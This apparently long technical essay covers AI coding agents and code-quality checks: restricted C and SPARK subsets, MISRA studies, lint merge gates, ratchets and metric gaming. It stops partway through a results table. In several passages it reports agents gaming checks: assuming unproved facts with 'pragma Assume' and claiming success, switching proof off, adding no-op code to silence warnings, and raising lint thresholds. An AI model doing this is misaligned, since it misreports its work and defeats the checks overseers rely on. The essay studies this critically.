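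Early work also found little evidence that models write better code in typed languages. In *MultiPL-E*, Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues (2022) translated HumanEval and MBPP into 18 other languages and found that static type checking neither helped nor hindered the three models they tested. Those models wrote each program in one go. Types may help today's agents more, because agents can read the compiler's errors and try again.

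GitHub itself gives a simpler reason for TypeScript's growth, which is that popular web frameworks, including Next.js, Angular and Astro, now set up new projects in TypeScript by default. This would have increased TypeScript's share even without AI. It may also have magnified AI's effect, because an agent will normally keep using the language a project starts in.

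## What does a restricted language subset achieve?

A restricted subset removes features from a language, whereas TypeScript still allows almost everything that JavaScript does. Features are often removed because the language doesn't define what they do in every case. If a C program reads the eleventh item of a ten-item list, it may crash, return whatever is in memory or appear to work. C programmers call this undefined behaviour. Many engineers can't simply switch languages, because C dominates embedded systems, the computers inside other devices. *A Rationale-Based Classification* (2021) attributes C's dominance to its efficiency, concise code and easy access to hardware, among other things.

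Banning a feature can also let tools analyze programs in ways they otherwise couldn't. For example, if functions are allowed to call themselves, a tool may be unable to work out how much memory a program needs. A restricted subset may also help readers by giving them fewer constructs to know.

### The Power of Ten

Holzmann's *The Power of Ten* sets out ten rules for safety-critical C at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Most coding guidelines have well over a hundred rules, and Holzmann argued that they have little effect on what programmers do and that tools can rarely check them all. His rules ban `goto`, functions that call themselves, and requests for more memory after start-up, and they limit functions to about 60 lines. Code must also produce no warnings from the compiler or static analyser, so programmers have to rewrite code even when a warning is mistaken.

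The second rule requires every loop to have a maximum number of repetitions that a tool can easily prove. This function counts the orders in a linked list, where each order points to the next:

```c
int count_orders(const struct order *item) {
    int count = 0;
    while (item != NULL) {
        count++;
        item = item->next;
    }
    return count;
}
```

If a bug makes the last order point back to the first, the loop never ends. Holzmann's remedy is an explicit limit:

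```c
#define MAX_ORDERS 1000

int count_orders(const struct order *item) {
    for (int count = 0; count <= MAX_ORDERS; count++) {
        if (item == NULL) {
            return count;
        }
        item = item->next;
    }
    return -1;
}
```

Now the loop always ends, and a result of −1 means the list was too long. Holzmann would also trigger an assertion at that point. Another of the ten rules requires every caller to check for −1.

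The reader of the new version learns how many orders the program expects, but also has more to check. For example, if the function used `<` instead of `<=`, it would reject a valid list of exactly 1,000 orders. The function's cyclomatic complexity also rises from 2 to 3 and its cognitive complexity from 1 to 3, so code that is easier for a tool to analyse can score worse on complexity.

### MISRA C and C++

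The Motor Industry Software Reliability Association (MISRA) publishes much longer lists of rules. Its C++ list has 226 rules in the 2008 edition and 179 in the 2023 edition, according to SonarSource's *MISRA C compliance*. Some rules are only advisory. Umer (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models (LLMs)*, explains that the aviation standard DO-178C requires developers to follow a defined coding standard such as MISRA C++.

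| Rule | Edition | Example of what it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| The condition of an `if` must be a true-or-false value | C++:2008 | `if (stock = 3)` |
| Expressions should depend little on operator precedence | C++:2008 | Misreading `2 - 4 / 2` |
| Automatic conversions between whole-number types must not change whether negative numbers are allowed | C++:2008 | −1 turning into a huge positive number |
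| Code should not be "commented out" | C:2012 | Old code left among the comments |
| A function should have a single exit, at its end | C:2012 | A function returning before it has released a resource |

The first two rules cover patterns from the C experiment on atoms of confusion.

The single-exit rule may make code harder to read. Öztop (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of the Commonly Used Code Generated by Large Language Models*, describes early returns as a common practice that improves readability in ordinary software. The second version of `count_orders` breaks the rule by returning from inside the loop. Holzmann allows this because an early return is often the simplest way to handle an error.

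### SPARK

SPARK is a subset of the programming language Ada that leaves out features which would prevent automatic proof. Programmers add contracts to their functions. A precondition states what must be true before a call, and a postcondition states what will be true afterwards. The GNATprove tool turns the code and contracts into mathematical statements called proof obligations and passes them to automatic provers.

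A proof at the Silver level shows that the program can't fail with a run-time error, such as a number too large for its type. Gold adds proofs that functions do what their contracts specify.

GNATprove can't prove that adding two arbitrary integers is safe, because the sum may be too large. Narrower types solve the problem:

```ada
subtype Quantity is Integer range 0 .. 1_000;

function Add (A, B : Quantity) return Integer is (A + B);
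```

The sum can't exceed 2,000, so the proof succeeds. The reader also learns what range of quantities the program expects.

### How well models follow MISRA

Umer asked free versions of ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Gemini, Meta AI and Microsoft Copilot for C++ code that fully complied with MISRA and calculated checksums, which are used to detect corrupted data. The programs had 52 to 69 lines. A static analyser found 13 violations in DeepSeek's program (which didn't compile), 18 in ChatGPT's, 25 in Copilot's, 32 in Gemini's and 67 in Meta AI's.

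Twelve of ChatGPT's 18 violations came from one line that listed eight test values. Some repairs were superficial. When Umer pointed out that Copilot's code never used a checksum it had calculated, Copilot added `(void)xorChecksum;`, which mentions the variable but does nothing with it. The study covered only one task and one program per model, which is too little to rank the models, and the models are now old.

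Better instructions helped in a larger test. *Reducing MISRA violations in LLM-generated code by 83%* tested four models, including GPT-5 and o3, on 26 C++ tasks, with 20 runs per condition. The researchers identified the rules each model broke most often, then added short instructions on the top three, five or ten to the prompt. Without these instructions, the models averaged 23 to 29 violations per 1,000 lines. The instructions cut violations by 44% to 83%, and GPT-5 and o3 reached about 4 per 1,000 lines.

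The 83% in the title is therefore the best result. Most of the original violations were of an advisory rule against standard names for integer types, such as `int`. Replacing `int` with a name that includes its size is easy, so much of the improvement may have little to do with safety. The share of programs that passed their tests also fell significantly for GPT-4.1 with three rules and for o3 with ten. Umer's programs had nearly 500 violations per 1,000 lines, but under a different edition of MISRA, so violation counts are hard to compare between studies.

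A program with few rule violations may still not work. For a student report, Öztop had six AI tools each write two C algorithms three times. On the harder algorithm, Claude's three programs averaged one violation each but only one worked, while ChatGPT's three all worked despite averaging 5.3. Three attempts per tool are too few to show that compliance makes code less reliable. About half of the violations on this task (68 of 132) were of the single-exit rule, though Holzmann permits functions with more than one exit.

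Human-written code also breaks coding rules. *Generation and Verification* (2026) compared AI-written code with production code from the car-parts supplier AUMOVIO. The human-written C averaged 2.45 violations per function on one checker and 2.20 on another, more than any AI version. In C++, however, the human-written code had the fewest violations of coding patterns. The checkers detect only familiar patterns, so a model can improve its score without writing safer code, according to the study.

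Models can also repair existing violations. Koide, Mochimaru and Sawai report in *Agentic AI for a Zero-Accident Future* that a system at Woven by Toyota resolved 81.5% of the violations in driver-assistance code. One agent proposes a fix, a second reviews its readability and a third checks it against the rules. An engineer then decides whether to accept it. The company also reports that 97.1% of the generated code was syntactically correct. Neither figure shows whether the repaired code still worked or was easier to understand.

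### AdaCore's experiments with SPARK

AdaCore's *Challenging Agentic AI with SPARK using OpenUxAS* (2026) describes what happened when an agent had to write code that could be proved. M. Anthony Aiello, a product manager at AdaCore, asked the agent to translate part of a US Air Force research system for coordinating drones from C++ into SPARK. AdaCore sells SPARK tools, so it has an interest in the outcome.

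The agent first wrote requirements and tests for the C++ code. It then wrote about 1,000 lines of SPARK, compared the two versions' outputs and corrected the differences. The SPARK version worked, and Aiello liked its variable names, its use of constants and how it declared variables close to where it used them.

But when Aiello asked for a Silver proof, the agent could prove almost nothing. It filled the code with annotations that declared the failed checks justified. The main part of the program had more than ten levels of nesting, including five nested loops. Under Sonar's rules, a single `if` inside ten other structures adds 11 points to cognitive complexity. The agent had also copied general number types such as `Int32` and `Real64` from the C++ code, so the prover had no useful limits on their values.

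Aiello spent a couple of weeks, on and off, working through these problems with the agent. It split the code into the smallest functions possible. Where each pass through a loop was independent of the others, it moved the body of the loop into a separate function, so the prover no longer had to reason about earlier passes and a reader could see that they didn't matter. The agent also used the requirements, the message formats and the C++ code to work out narrow ranges for the numbers.

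Some calculations needed extra statements about the range of their results, including one about the sine function that Aiello accepted without a formal proof. The last obstacle was an error in the C++ code, which the agent had copied. The code could calculate a negative or almost infinite width for the area a sensor covered, so Aiello and the agent had to set sensible limits before the proof could succeed.

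Aiello recorded the lessons in a skill file, a set of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of work. The agent completed the Silver proof automatically with only the first draft of this file.

The agent's habits persisted, though. In a later project described in AdaCore's *MARS Rover GNC* (2026), an agent proved a rover's position-tracking code to Silver in about four hours, but it had first written the same section of code twice and used the general type `Float` throughout the calculations. The skill file includes an instruction to use narrow types, but Aiello found agents' compliance "hit or miss".

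By August, an agent could write an entire program that stores an AI's past sessions and prove it to SPARK's Silver level in just over a week, without declaring any checks justified. AdaCore's *memcp* (2026) reports that the agent still ignored 148 warnings, some of them about calls to a database written in C, which SPARK can't analyse. The agent had described one database function as if it always returned the same answer, which could have made the proof unsound.

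### What a proof leaves for the reviewer

AdaCore argues that people who review SPARK code need to read only the public functions and their contracts carefully, and can skim the rest. This could save more work than making every line easier to read. But a Silver-level proof rules out only run-time errors, and a Gold-level proof shows only that the code meets its contract, which may itself be wrong or incomplete.

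*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a larger project at the security company secunet. Agents running GPT-5.5 and then Claude Opus 4.8 wrote most of a 77,700-line collection of security software, and GNATprove proved all 49,280 proof obligations. In one program, the agent had swapped two inputs used to calculate an encryption key. No contract covered their order, so every proof passed. Philipp found the mistake only when the program failed to exchange encrypted data with another program.

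Philipp's agent also tried to get around the prover. In an early project, it used `pragma Assume`, which makes the prover accept a statement without proof, and then reported success. After Philipp banned this, the agent switched off proof in many parts of the code. A complete ban on this wouldn't work, because some code, such as network access, has to stay outside SPARK.

Philipp called the finished code "reviewable but not always clean". The agent had copied logic between variants of an encryption method instead of sharing it, and some comments contradicted the code, neither of which GNATprove checks for.

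### Do subsets help people understand code?

The proofs show that a subset can help tools, but the claim that subsets help people rests mostly on experts' opinions. Holzmann reports that developers often find the ten rules make code clearer, but gives no measurements. Aiello likewise argues that modular, readable code is easier to prove. Neither compared how well people understood restricted and unrestricted versions of a program.

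Experiments on misread patterns support a few individual rules, but the evidence against reusing variables, which Holzmann also discourages, is mixed.

Proof can also add code that people have to read. The agent in the rover project wrote about ten lemmas, which are functions with empty bodies that exist only to help the prover. *Generation and Verification* points out that redundant branches take up memory in embedded systems and make timing harder to analyse.

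Many of the rules were written to prevent human mistakes, but some still suit models. Umer's five programs contained 44 automatic conversions that changed whether a number could be negative. *Mitigating Risks to Dependability from Vibe-Coding C for Embedded Systems* found that models do poorly on tasks that involve direct access to memory. According to Parasoft, which sells checking tools, MISRA relaxes some rules for traditional code generators but not for language models, because language models' output is less predictable.

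### Languages designed for models

*Which programming language is best suited for LLM-based generation?* recommends guardrails for a new language designed for AI. These could include refinement types, which attach conditions such as "greater than zero" to a value. The essay quotes Szymon Teżewski's name for this approach, "design by inconvenience", but predicts that JavaScript or Python will win in practice.

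One objection to a new language is that models would lack training data for it. AdaCore's experience with SPARK suggests that this matters less than it used to, since models have been trained on far less SPARK than Python, C or Rust. But SPARK has existing code and documentation to train on, and a new language would start with almost none.

The essay also accepts that people who plan to check the code have good reason to choose a language they know. In a new language, they would have to learn the notation before they could judge the program. A subset of C avoids this problem because anyone who knows C can read code that follows the Power of Ten.

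## How do lint rules and complexity budgets work as merge gates for agents?

A rule about complexity, naming or types changes a project only if someone enforces it. A team can automate part of the enforcement with a merge gate, a check that a change must pass before it enters the shared code.

### From edit to merge

Suppose a web shop caps each function's cyclomatic complexity at 10, and someone asks an agent to add gift-card payments. The agent edits `checkout`, the function that takes payment, and the harness runs the linter, which reports that `checkout` now scores 12. The agent moves the gift-card code into a separate function, and the harness runs the linter and the tests again. Once both pass, the agent opens a pull request. A server then repeats the checks and blocks the merge if any fails. If the agent has to repair something at this stage, every check should run again, because a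 repair can introduce a different fault, as *Bridging Generation and Training* (2026) points out.

The agent's own linter run only gives it feedback, so the merge gate runs the same linter again. The agent may forget to run the linter, run it on only one file, or edit its settings. The gate runs on a machine that the agent doesn't control, and it can take its settings from the shared code instead of from the agent's change.

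The gate may also check different code from what the agent checked, because it can combine the agent's change with everyone else's. Suppose the complexity limit is 10 and `checkout` scores 9. If two agents each add one `if`, each gets a score of 10 and passes, but the merged function scores 11 and fails.

The check inside the session is still worth having, because the agent can fix a fault most easily while it is working on the task. In *Stop burning tokens on code review*, an engineer who blogs as Swizec describes a team that produced 2,900 pull requests in a quarter. Its AI reviewer cost about $1,000 a week, and AI reviewers took 10 to 30 minutes to comment, so the author had often moved on by then. The team then had a model turn the mechanical parts of its written guidelines into lint rules, such as a ban on catching an error without logging it or passing it on. The slowest of these linters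 takes 27 seconds. They can't replace the AI reviewer entirely, because it occasionally caught a missing business requirement.

Many teams keep rules that a formatter or linter could handle in the agent's instruction file. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) calls this "lint leakage" and reports 58 confirmed cases. One project's file specified the indentation, maximum line length and naming style.

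### Absolute limits and ratchets

An absolute complexity limit is awkward in an old project. If `checkout` already scores 24, a limit of 10 blocks even a one-line bug fix in that function until someone rewrites most of it. A ratchet only requires that the score not rise, so the gate records 24 as the function's ceiling and lowers the ceiling whenever the score falls. New functions have no earlier score, so they have to meet the ordinary limit of 10.

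Say that gift cards need two new `if` statements. The table shows three ways an agent could add them.

| Agent's change | `checkout` | New function | Total | Limit of 10 | Ratchet per function | Ratchet on the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds both to `checkout` | 26 | None | 26 | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Puts both in a new function | 24 | 3 | 27 | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Does the same, and removes four repeated decisions from `checkout` | 20 | 3 | 23 | Fails | Passes | Passes |

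After the third change the ceiling for `checkout` drops to 20, so a later change that takes it to 21 will fail.

The per-function ratchet accepts the second version even though its total complexity is higher than the first's. A ratchet on the total would reject it, but would also block most new features, because they add decision points. A team that wants to limit the complexity of a whole change could give each pull request an allowance, say 15 points of added complexity, which would push agents towards smaller pull requests.

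Simple ratchet tools give agents one more reason to keep function names that no longer fit. These tools match functions by name, so if an agent renames `checkout`, the tool treats it as a new function with a score of 24 and rejects it.

Linters can apply the same idea to warnings. PVS-Studio's *Baselining analysis results (suppressing warnings for existing code)* (2026) describes how a team can hide all existing warnings when it adopts the analyser, without editing the source files, and see only those from new code. The old faults remain until somebody deals with them, and WhatsApp built a separate system to do that, according to *WhatsCode* (2025). The system collects existing lint issues, gives a model the 10 to 20 lines on each side of the issue and an expanded explanation of the rule, and prepares successful fixes for people to review.

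### Who may change the rules

A lint rule blocks a merge only when it is set to report errors rather than warnings. In *Using Linters to Direct Agents* (2025), Alvin Sng of Factory, which sells coding agents, recommends starting new rules for large migrations as warnings, tuning them, and then turning them into errors. Sng also advises putting an expiry date on any exception. Factory merges only code that passes the linter.

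The distinction matters less inside a session, because agents often act on non-blocking messages. In *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026) reported every changed function with a cyclomatic complexity above 6 to the agent that wrote it. Agents that received only complexity reports reworked 54% to 94% of those functions, depending on the model and benchmark, though some of the improvement came from just splitting functions.

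An agent that can edit the linter's settings can pass any lint gate, so a person should approve changes to those settings and any suppression of the most important rules. Abramov (2025), in *Suppressions of Suppressions*, recalls a lint rule at Facebook that reported attempts to switch off certain other rules, because breaking those could take the site down. A determined programmer could suppress that rule too. Abramov's answer is that whoever wants the exception has to convince the owner of the lint settings, and the gate can require that owner's approval.

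### Suppressions as a review signal

Abramov doesn't want to ban suppressions altogether, since rules are sometimes wrong or too strict. A suppression with a reason also tells a reviewer where the author departed from the rules:

```python
# Ticket 418: split this up when the old payment system goes.
# pylint: disable-next=too-many-branches
def checkout(order):
    ...
```

Suppressions are a problem because they stay in the code. *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found 7,357 of them in 46 Python projects, or one for every six files. In the ten projects examined closely, the number tended to keep growing, and 50.8% of the suppressions no longer suppressed any warning.

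A leftover suppression can hide a later fault. If someone simplifies `checkout` but leaves the suppression comment, the function can grow back to 30 branches without a warning. Hu and colleagues found 59 suppressions that may have unintentionally hidden a total of at least 184 later warnings. Pylint can report suppressions that do nothing, but this check is off by default, according to Pylint's *useless-suppression / I0021*. Teams that turn it on need a second setting to make it fail the run.

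The scope of a suppression also matters. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) describes an agent that decides whether each SonarQube warning is justified, then fixes or suppresses it. In Java, SonarQube offers a comment that silences every rule on one line and an annotation that silences one rule across a whole method or class. The agent is instructed to prefer the comment, because the annotation may hide warnings about code added later.

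Liargkovas, Panourgia and Spinellis (2023) found in *Quieting the Static* that false alarms accounted for only a minor share of suppressions, and that many suppressions added technical debt (shortcuts that make later work harder). Hu and colleagues give more weight to false alarms, misleading messages and badly chosen settings. Both studies examined suppressions by people. Agents use TypeScript's `any` far more readily than people do, so a gate for agents could sensibly count new suppressions and ask for a person's approval when the number rises.

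### Keeping only the revisions that are no worse

A ratchet can also work inside the loop, by discarding revisions that make the code worse. *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop* (Blyth, Licorish and colleagues, 2025) tested this with GPT-4o on 470 Python tasks, using Pylint to check for general faults and Bandit to check for security faults.

1. The analysers check the program, and the software runs its tests.
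2. The algorithm picks a few findings, favouring serious ones, and writes each into the code beside the line at fault.
3. GPT-4o rewrites the program.
4. The algorithm scores the new version and keeps it if the score is at least as good as before. It repeats the process for up to ten rounds.

The score of a program S is

f(S) = −(sum of the weights of its findings), if S passes all its tests

f(S) = −∞, if it fails any

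A security finding weighs 10, 20 or 30, depending on severity, and every Pylint finding weighs 3. A revision that removed one severe security flaw and added ten badly named variables would be acceptable, because both weigh 30.

When both versions fail their tests, the algorithm compares only their findings. This was common, since fewer than four in ten programs passed their tests at the start. The table shows the share of programs with each kind of finding, and the share that passed their tests, when GPT-4o saw one or five findings per round.

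| Share of programs | One: before | One: after | Five: before | Five: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security findings | 43.8% | 15.3% | 44.6% | 14.9% |
| Style findings | 85.6% | 32.6% | 85.8% | 11.4% |
| Reliability warnings | 59.1% | 21.7% | 57.1% | 13.1% |
| Error findings | 20.8% | 15.5% | 20.6% | 13.6% |
| All tests passed | 36.8% | 47.5% | 37.2% | 47.5% |

The analysers reported far fewer problems afterwards, especially with style. More programs also passed their tests, at least partly because later prompts included the test errors. But three findings became more common, including "too many branches", so some programs gained branches while losing other faults.

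One of the examples printed by Blyth and colleagues shows why the tests matter. Bandit flagged a function that inserted a table's name directly into a database query, because an attacker could put commands there. GPT-4o replaced the name with a placeholder, `?`, and Blyth and colleagues count the problem as resolved. But the database is SQLite, which accepts placeholders for values and not for table names, so the new query fails every time. A test that called the function with a real table would catch this. In a review of the field, Kadam likewise found that analyser loops preserved correctness mainly when they included tests or a similar safeguard.

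The analysers that guided the revisions also produced the "after" figures for findings, so the results don't show that people would find the code easier to read.

### Böckeler's experiment

The software developer Birgitta Böckeler describes a more realistic trial in *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* (2026). Agents rebuilt an internal dashboard that shows community managers how people use their chat spaces. They had almost no written guidance on code quality, to test how far automatic checks alone would take them. The agents mostly used Claude Sonnet and Cursor's Composer 2. This is one practitioner's project, and it has no comparison version built without the checks.

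Four limits caught the most typical faults: arguments per function, file length, function length, and cyclomatic complexity. ESLint, a popular linter for JavaScript and TypeScript, enabled none of them by default, so Böckeler had to switch them on.

Böckeler also rewrote some of the linter's messages to include advice. In the message for `any`, Böckeler asked the agent to weigh the safety of a proper type against the clutter of an unnecessary one, and to give a reason if it suppressed the rule. For numerical limits, the agent could raise the threshold slightly if refactoring was impossible or not worthwhile. The rule would then report the function again if it got worse. The list of exceptions turned out to be a good place to start a code review.

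Cyclomatic complexity was the only limit that the agent kept raising. When Böckeler pressed it, the agent suggested good refactorings, so it could have complied. The lint message for that rule included no advice, and the agent had no instruction to treat raising the threshold as a rare exception. This suggests that the wording of a lint message can matter as much as the threshold, although we can't rule out other causes from one project.

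The length limits led the agent to break long functions into smaller ones, which was often useful. But Böckeler also saw the dashboard's React components gain more and more properties as the agent split them up. React pages are built from nested components that pass data to one another as properties. If a chart needs a date range and sits inside four other components, each of the four may have to accept the range and pass it on without using it. Every component was short, but a reader had to trace a value through more of them to find its source.

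Rules about structure worked better than expected. Böckeler divided the code into layers and used a tool to forbid certain connections between them. For example, the code that contacts outside services could not import the layer above it. The agent broke these rules a handful of times and corrected itself after reading the error.

### OpenAI's custom linters

OpenAI used similar rules on a much larger scale. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an internal product in which the company's Codex agent wrote every line, including the tests and the linters. After five months it had about a million lines of code and roughly 1,500 merged pull requests, from a team that grew from three engineers to seven. People could review the changes but didn't have to.

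The team divided each part of the business into fixed layers, and linters rejected any import that went in the wrong direction. Other custom rules covered logging, data type names and file size. As in Böckeler's project, the error messages included repair instructions. Within these rules, the agent could write code as it liked. Lopopolo accepts that the result doesn't always suit human taste, as long as it is correct, maintainable and clear to later agents.

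Despite these rules, the team kept few gates that could hold up a merge. If a test failed intermittently, the team often reran it later instead of delaying the change. Lopopolo argues that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive" in this project, and that the same practice would be irresponsible in a slower one.

Linters didn't prevent the code from deteriorating. At first, the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop". They later wrote down their main principles and had agents regularly search for violations and propose fixes, most of which a person can review in under a minute. OpenAI sells Codex, and its post includes no measurements of code quality. The post therefore shows that a team can work this way, but not how much the linters contributed.

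### Thresholds and before-and-after data

Neither Böckeler nor Lopopolo gives the numerical limits they used. Chapados and colleagues used a limit of 6 in their experiment, which is stricter than McCabe's traditional 10, but they didn't compare it with other values. A team has to choose a limit based on its own code, for example by checking which functions exceed a proposed limit and whether its reviewers agree that those are the hard ones.

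*A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) has the closest thing to before-and-after data from many teams. It examined projects before and after they adopted coding agents, and graded each one on how mature its practices for working with AI were.

| Increase after adoption | Least mature practices | More mature practices |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive complexity | 52.7% | 26.7% |
| Static-analysis warnings | 24.1% | 14.0% |

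Both groups got worse, but the more mature projects declined by about half as much. The study covers the configuration files that teams wrote for their agents, not merge gates. Teams that write these files carefully probably also review code more carefully, so the files may explain only part of the difference.

He et al., who found a similar rise in complexity after projects adopted Cursor, suggest project-wide limits. A poor score could trigger a period of refactoring, or the tool could offer less new code until the team has cleaned up its existing code.

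### The case against strict limits

False alarms can do more damage with agents than with people. A programmer can dismiss a mistaken warning, but *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) found that when a warning contradicted the task, models tended to follow the warning and break the program. For example, suppose a shop has to send a supplier MD5 checksums, an old format that security tools often forbid. If an agent switches to a newer format to satisfy the linter, the supplier will reject every file. The paper recommends removing such warnings before the model sees them. It also found that rules with a small, local fix helped most.

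Strict limits may also encourage refactoring for its own sake. Whenever Böckeler enabled a new set of rules, the linter flagged more issues, some important and some irrelevant, which raised the worry that an agent could keep over-engineering the code. The repeated requests to refactor already clean code in *Your Wish Is My Commit* show what that could look like. Complexity and other measures improved mostly in the first of ten rounds, while later rounds added code and made classes depend more on one another. In student projects, GPT-5.5 extracted an average of 22.6 new functions or classes and merged only 0.1 back into the code that used them.

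Those agents were answering a vague request with no natural end, whereas an agent can stop once its code meets a fixed limit. A team loses that advantage if it keeps adding rules or tightening the limits.

The remaining objection is that passing the checks can give false assurance. Böckeler's checks worked best within single files and functions, and the dashboard still had serious problems across files. Changing how users choose a date range meant editing more than 40 files, because the agent had repeated the same parameters at every level. An AI review of the overall design identified the cause and also found three nearly identical files that handled requests to the server.

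Tests can give the same false confidence. The tests for one file in the dashboard ran every statement in it (100% statement coverage), but when a tool introduced small deliberate faults into the file, the tests missed 13 of them. A merge gate that relied on those tests would have let any of the 13 through.

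## What happens when an AI optimises for a readability metric?

A team that blocks merges of code above a complexity limit, or asks an agent to clear lint warnings, turns a metric into a target. According to Goodhart's law, a measure that becomes a target tends to stop measuring what people chose it to measure.

In ordinary code, a high complexity score and slow reading often share a cause. A complicated task leads the programmer to write a long, nested function that takes time to follow. The correlation of 0.54 between cognitive complexity and reading time comes from snippets that nobody had tuned to the metric. An agent that has to lower the score can change only what the tool counts and leave the task just as complicated. Improta and colleagues found that complexity metrics provided little information about a function beyond its size, which makes this easier because an agent can shorten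 every function without shortening the program.

A milder problem arises even when the agent does nothing clever. Suppose a model writes several versions of a function and a tool keeps the one with the best score. If score and clarity have a linear relationship with correlation *r*, and we measure both in standard deviations, then on average

gain in clarity = r × gain in score

With normally distributed scores, the highest-scoring of four versions is about 1.03 standard deviations above the average score. If the correlation between score and clarity (*r*) is 0.5, its clarity is about 0.5 standard deviations above average. With sixteen versions, the figures are about 1.8 and 0.9. The score rises more than clarity does, but the code still gets clearer. Clarity stops improving when the correlation disappears because the generator has found changes that raise the score without making the code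 clearer.

### Meeting a budget by splitting a function

The function that counts overdue invoices has a cognitive complexity of 6. Suppose the team's complexity budget is 4 per function. An agent can meet it by moving both ifs into a helper:

```python
def count_overdue(invoices, today):
    total = 0
    for invoice in invoices:
        total += check_invoice(invoice, today)
    return total

def check_invoice(invoice, today):
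    if not invoice.paid:
        if invoice.due < today:
            return 1
    return 0
```

The loop still adds 1 to the score. In the helper, the outer `if` adds 1 instead of 2 and the inner one adds 2 instead of 3, because the nesting count restarts at zero in each function. The two functions score 1 and 3, so both pass.

The program still makes the same decisions in the same order. To find out when the total goes up, a reader has to combine the loop with both conditions, as before, but now they are in two places. The name `check_invoice` gives no hint of what the returned number means.

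Another edit also meets the budget. The agent could keep one function and join the two conditions:

```python
        if not invoice.paid and invoice.due < today:
            total += 1
```

Under Sonar's rules, the loop adds 1, the `if` adds 2 and the `and` adds 1, for a total of 4. This edit removes a level of nesting instead of moving it elsewhere, so the lower score reflects cleaner code, as Sonar intended. But the gate accepts both edits, and an agent trying to minimise the score per function would choose the split.

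### When a helper function helps the reader

Many programmers would defend the split on principle. *How Developers Extract Functions* (2022) quotes Robert Martin's popular guide *Clean Code*, in which Martin recommends very small functions but admits he can't cite any research showing they are better. Developers also disagree about how far to split code. When several developers reorganised the same code in the paper's experiment, the number of functions they extracted ranged from 3 to 10.

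Da Costa, Gheyi and colleagues (2026), in *Refactoring for Novices in Java*, tested how extracting code into a helper function affects readers. They asked 32 undergraduates to work out the output of eight programs of 6 to 18 lines while an eye tracker followed their gaze. Each student saw four programs with all the code in one function and four with part of it in a helper. The table shows the median time spent on the whole program.

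| Task | What the helper contains | One function | With helper | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of a square | A formula | 7.7 s | 14.9 s | Yes |
| Sum of 1 to *n* | A formula | 15.9 s | 30.9 s | Yes |
| Counting even numbers | The condition of an `if` | 28.3 s | 36.3 s | No |
| Multiples of three | A loop with an `if` | 39.2 s | 49.0 s | No |
| Number of digits | A loop | 66.4 s | 38.2 s | No |
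| Factorial | A loop | 81.3 s | 22.1 s | Yes |
| Highest grade | A loop with an `if` | 92.6 s | 32.3 s | No |
| Next prime | A loop with an `if` | 132.6 s | 61.6 s | No |

Across all eight programs, extraction made no significant difference to the time students took. It helped most with the factorial, probably because a student who sees `calculateFactorial(5)` can work out 120 without tracing the loop. With the square, `side * side` is as easy to understand as any name, so the helper only adds a second place to look.

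The invoice split most resembles the program that counts even numbers, where the researchers moved a condition out of a loop and into a helper. Students spent 9.8 seconds on the affected lines instead of 4.7, a significant difference. However, those lines included the helper's heading, so there was more to read. A name such as `is_overdue` might have let them skip the helper, but skipping is safe only if the name is accurate, as the `validate_user` example shows.

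About 16 students, all novices, read each version. Professionals may make better use of names. But these programs fitted on one screen, and in a real project the helper may be in another file.

Opinions again differed from performance. In a separate survey of 58 novices, many preferred the version of the summing program with a helper, mostly because they thought breaking up the code made it more readable. But participants in the experiment took about twice as long with that version.

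### Adding comments and deleting code

The Maintainability Index offers an even easier route. The invoice function has an index of roughly 113 before any comment bonus. If an agent adds three comments that each repeat the line below, such as "Add one to the total", the comment term in Micro Focus's formula adds

50 sin(√(2.46 × 3 ÷ 7)) ≈ 43 points

If the tool also counts comments as lines of code, the function loses about 6 of those points for its extra length.

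*MoTCoder* (2023) trains a model to write modular solutions and scores them with a version of the index that includes a comment term. It takes the higher scores to suggest that the code is easier to understand and modify. Better structure would raise the index, but so would shorter programs or more comments.

Deleting code also raises the Maintainability Index. Kadam cites a case from *From Metrics to Improvement* (2026), by Islam, Soveizi and colleagues, in which effectively empty output scored 100% on the index and had no code smells.

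### Code that got worse as its score rose

In *LLM Agent-Assisted Reverse Engineering with Quantitative Readability Metrics*, Archibald and Thijssen (2026) observed agents making code harder to read while improving its readability score. The agents were cleaning up the output of a decompiler, which turns machine code back into C. To make sure the agents didn't change what the program did, the researchers compiled each new version and compared its structure with that of the original machine code.

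Similarity scores rose from 0.5–0.7 to 0.85–0.95 within a few rounds, but code that had become fairly readable became less readable, because staying close to the machine code was the easiest way to raise the score. In one function, a variable called `result` became `rax`, the name of a processor register, and a list lookup became arithmetic on memory addresses.

Similarity was never meant to measure readability, so it was a poor target. A team makes the same mistake if it wants readable code but only measures whether the tests pass. The harder case is a metric that does track quality in ordinary code, and Kadam's experiments provide the best evidence on it.

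### Kadam's re-evaluation

Of the 628 studies in Kadam's review, only 70 measured any aspect of quality other than correctness and the one their technique was meant to improve. Kadam therefore tested ten techniques under the same conditions in October 2026. In the main experiment, Kadam used Claude Opus 5.5, gpt-oss-120b and two versions of Gemma 4, and ran every configuration three times.

Every technique got the same number of model calls per task, set at 1, 4, 8 or 16. A technique that makes four calls should beat a single attempt even if its method adds nothing, so the fair comparison is with best-of-*n*, which uses the same number of calls to generate separate solutions. Kadam's version discards solutions that fail the task's example tests, then keeps the one with the fewest analyser findings, weighted by severity.

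The analyser loop follows the design of Blyth and colleagues, with up to three findings per round from the analysers Pylint, Bandit and Safety. The other techniques that need no training are asking for quality, planning first, having the model criticise its own code, adding a second agent as reviewer, and supplying style guides and examples.

The table shows results for Claude Opus 5.5 with four calls, except for the single attempt, which used one. Issues are maintainability problems that SonarQube reports, complexity is the average cognitive complexity per function, and the LLM judge gives a score from 1 to 5.

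| Technique | Issues per 1,000 lines | Complexity | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 21.37 | 7.68 | 4.30 |
| Quality instructions | 20.01 | 7.53 | 4.42 |
| Planning first | 18.71 | 7.32 | 4.59 |
| Self-criticism | 20.45 | 7.54 | 4.31 |
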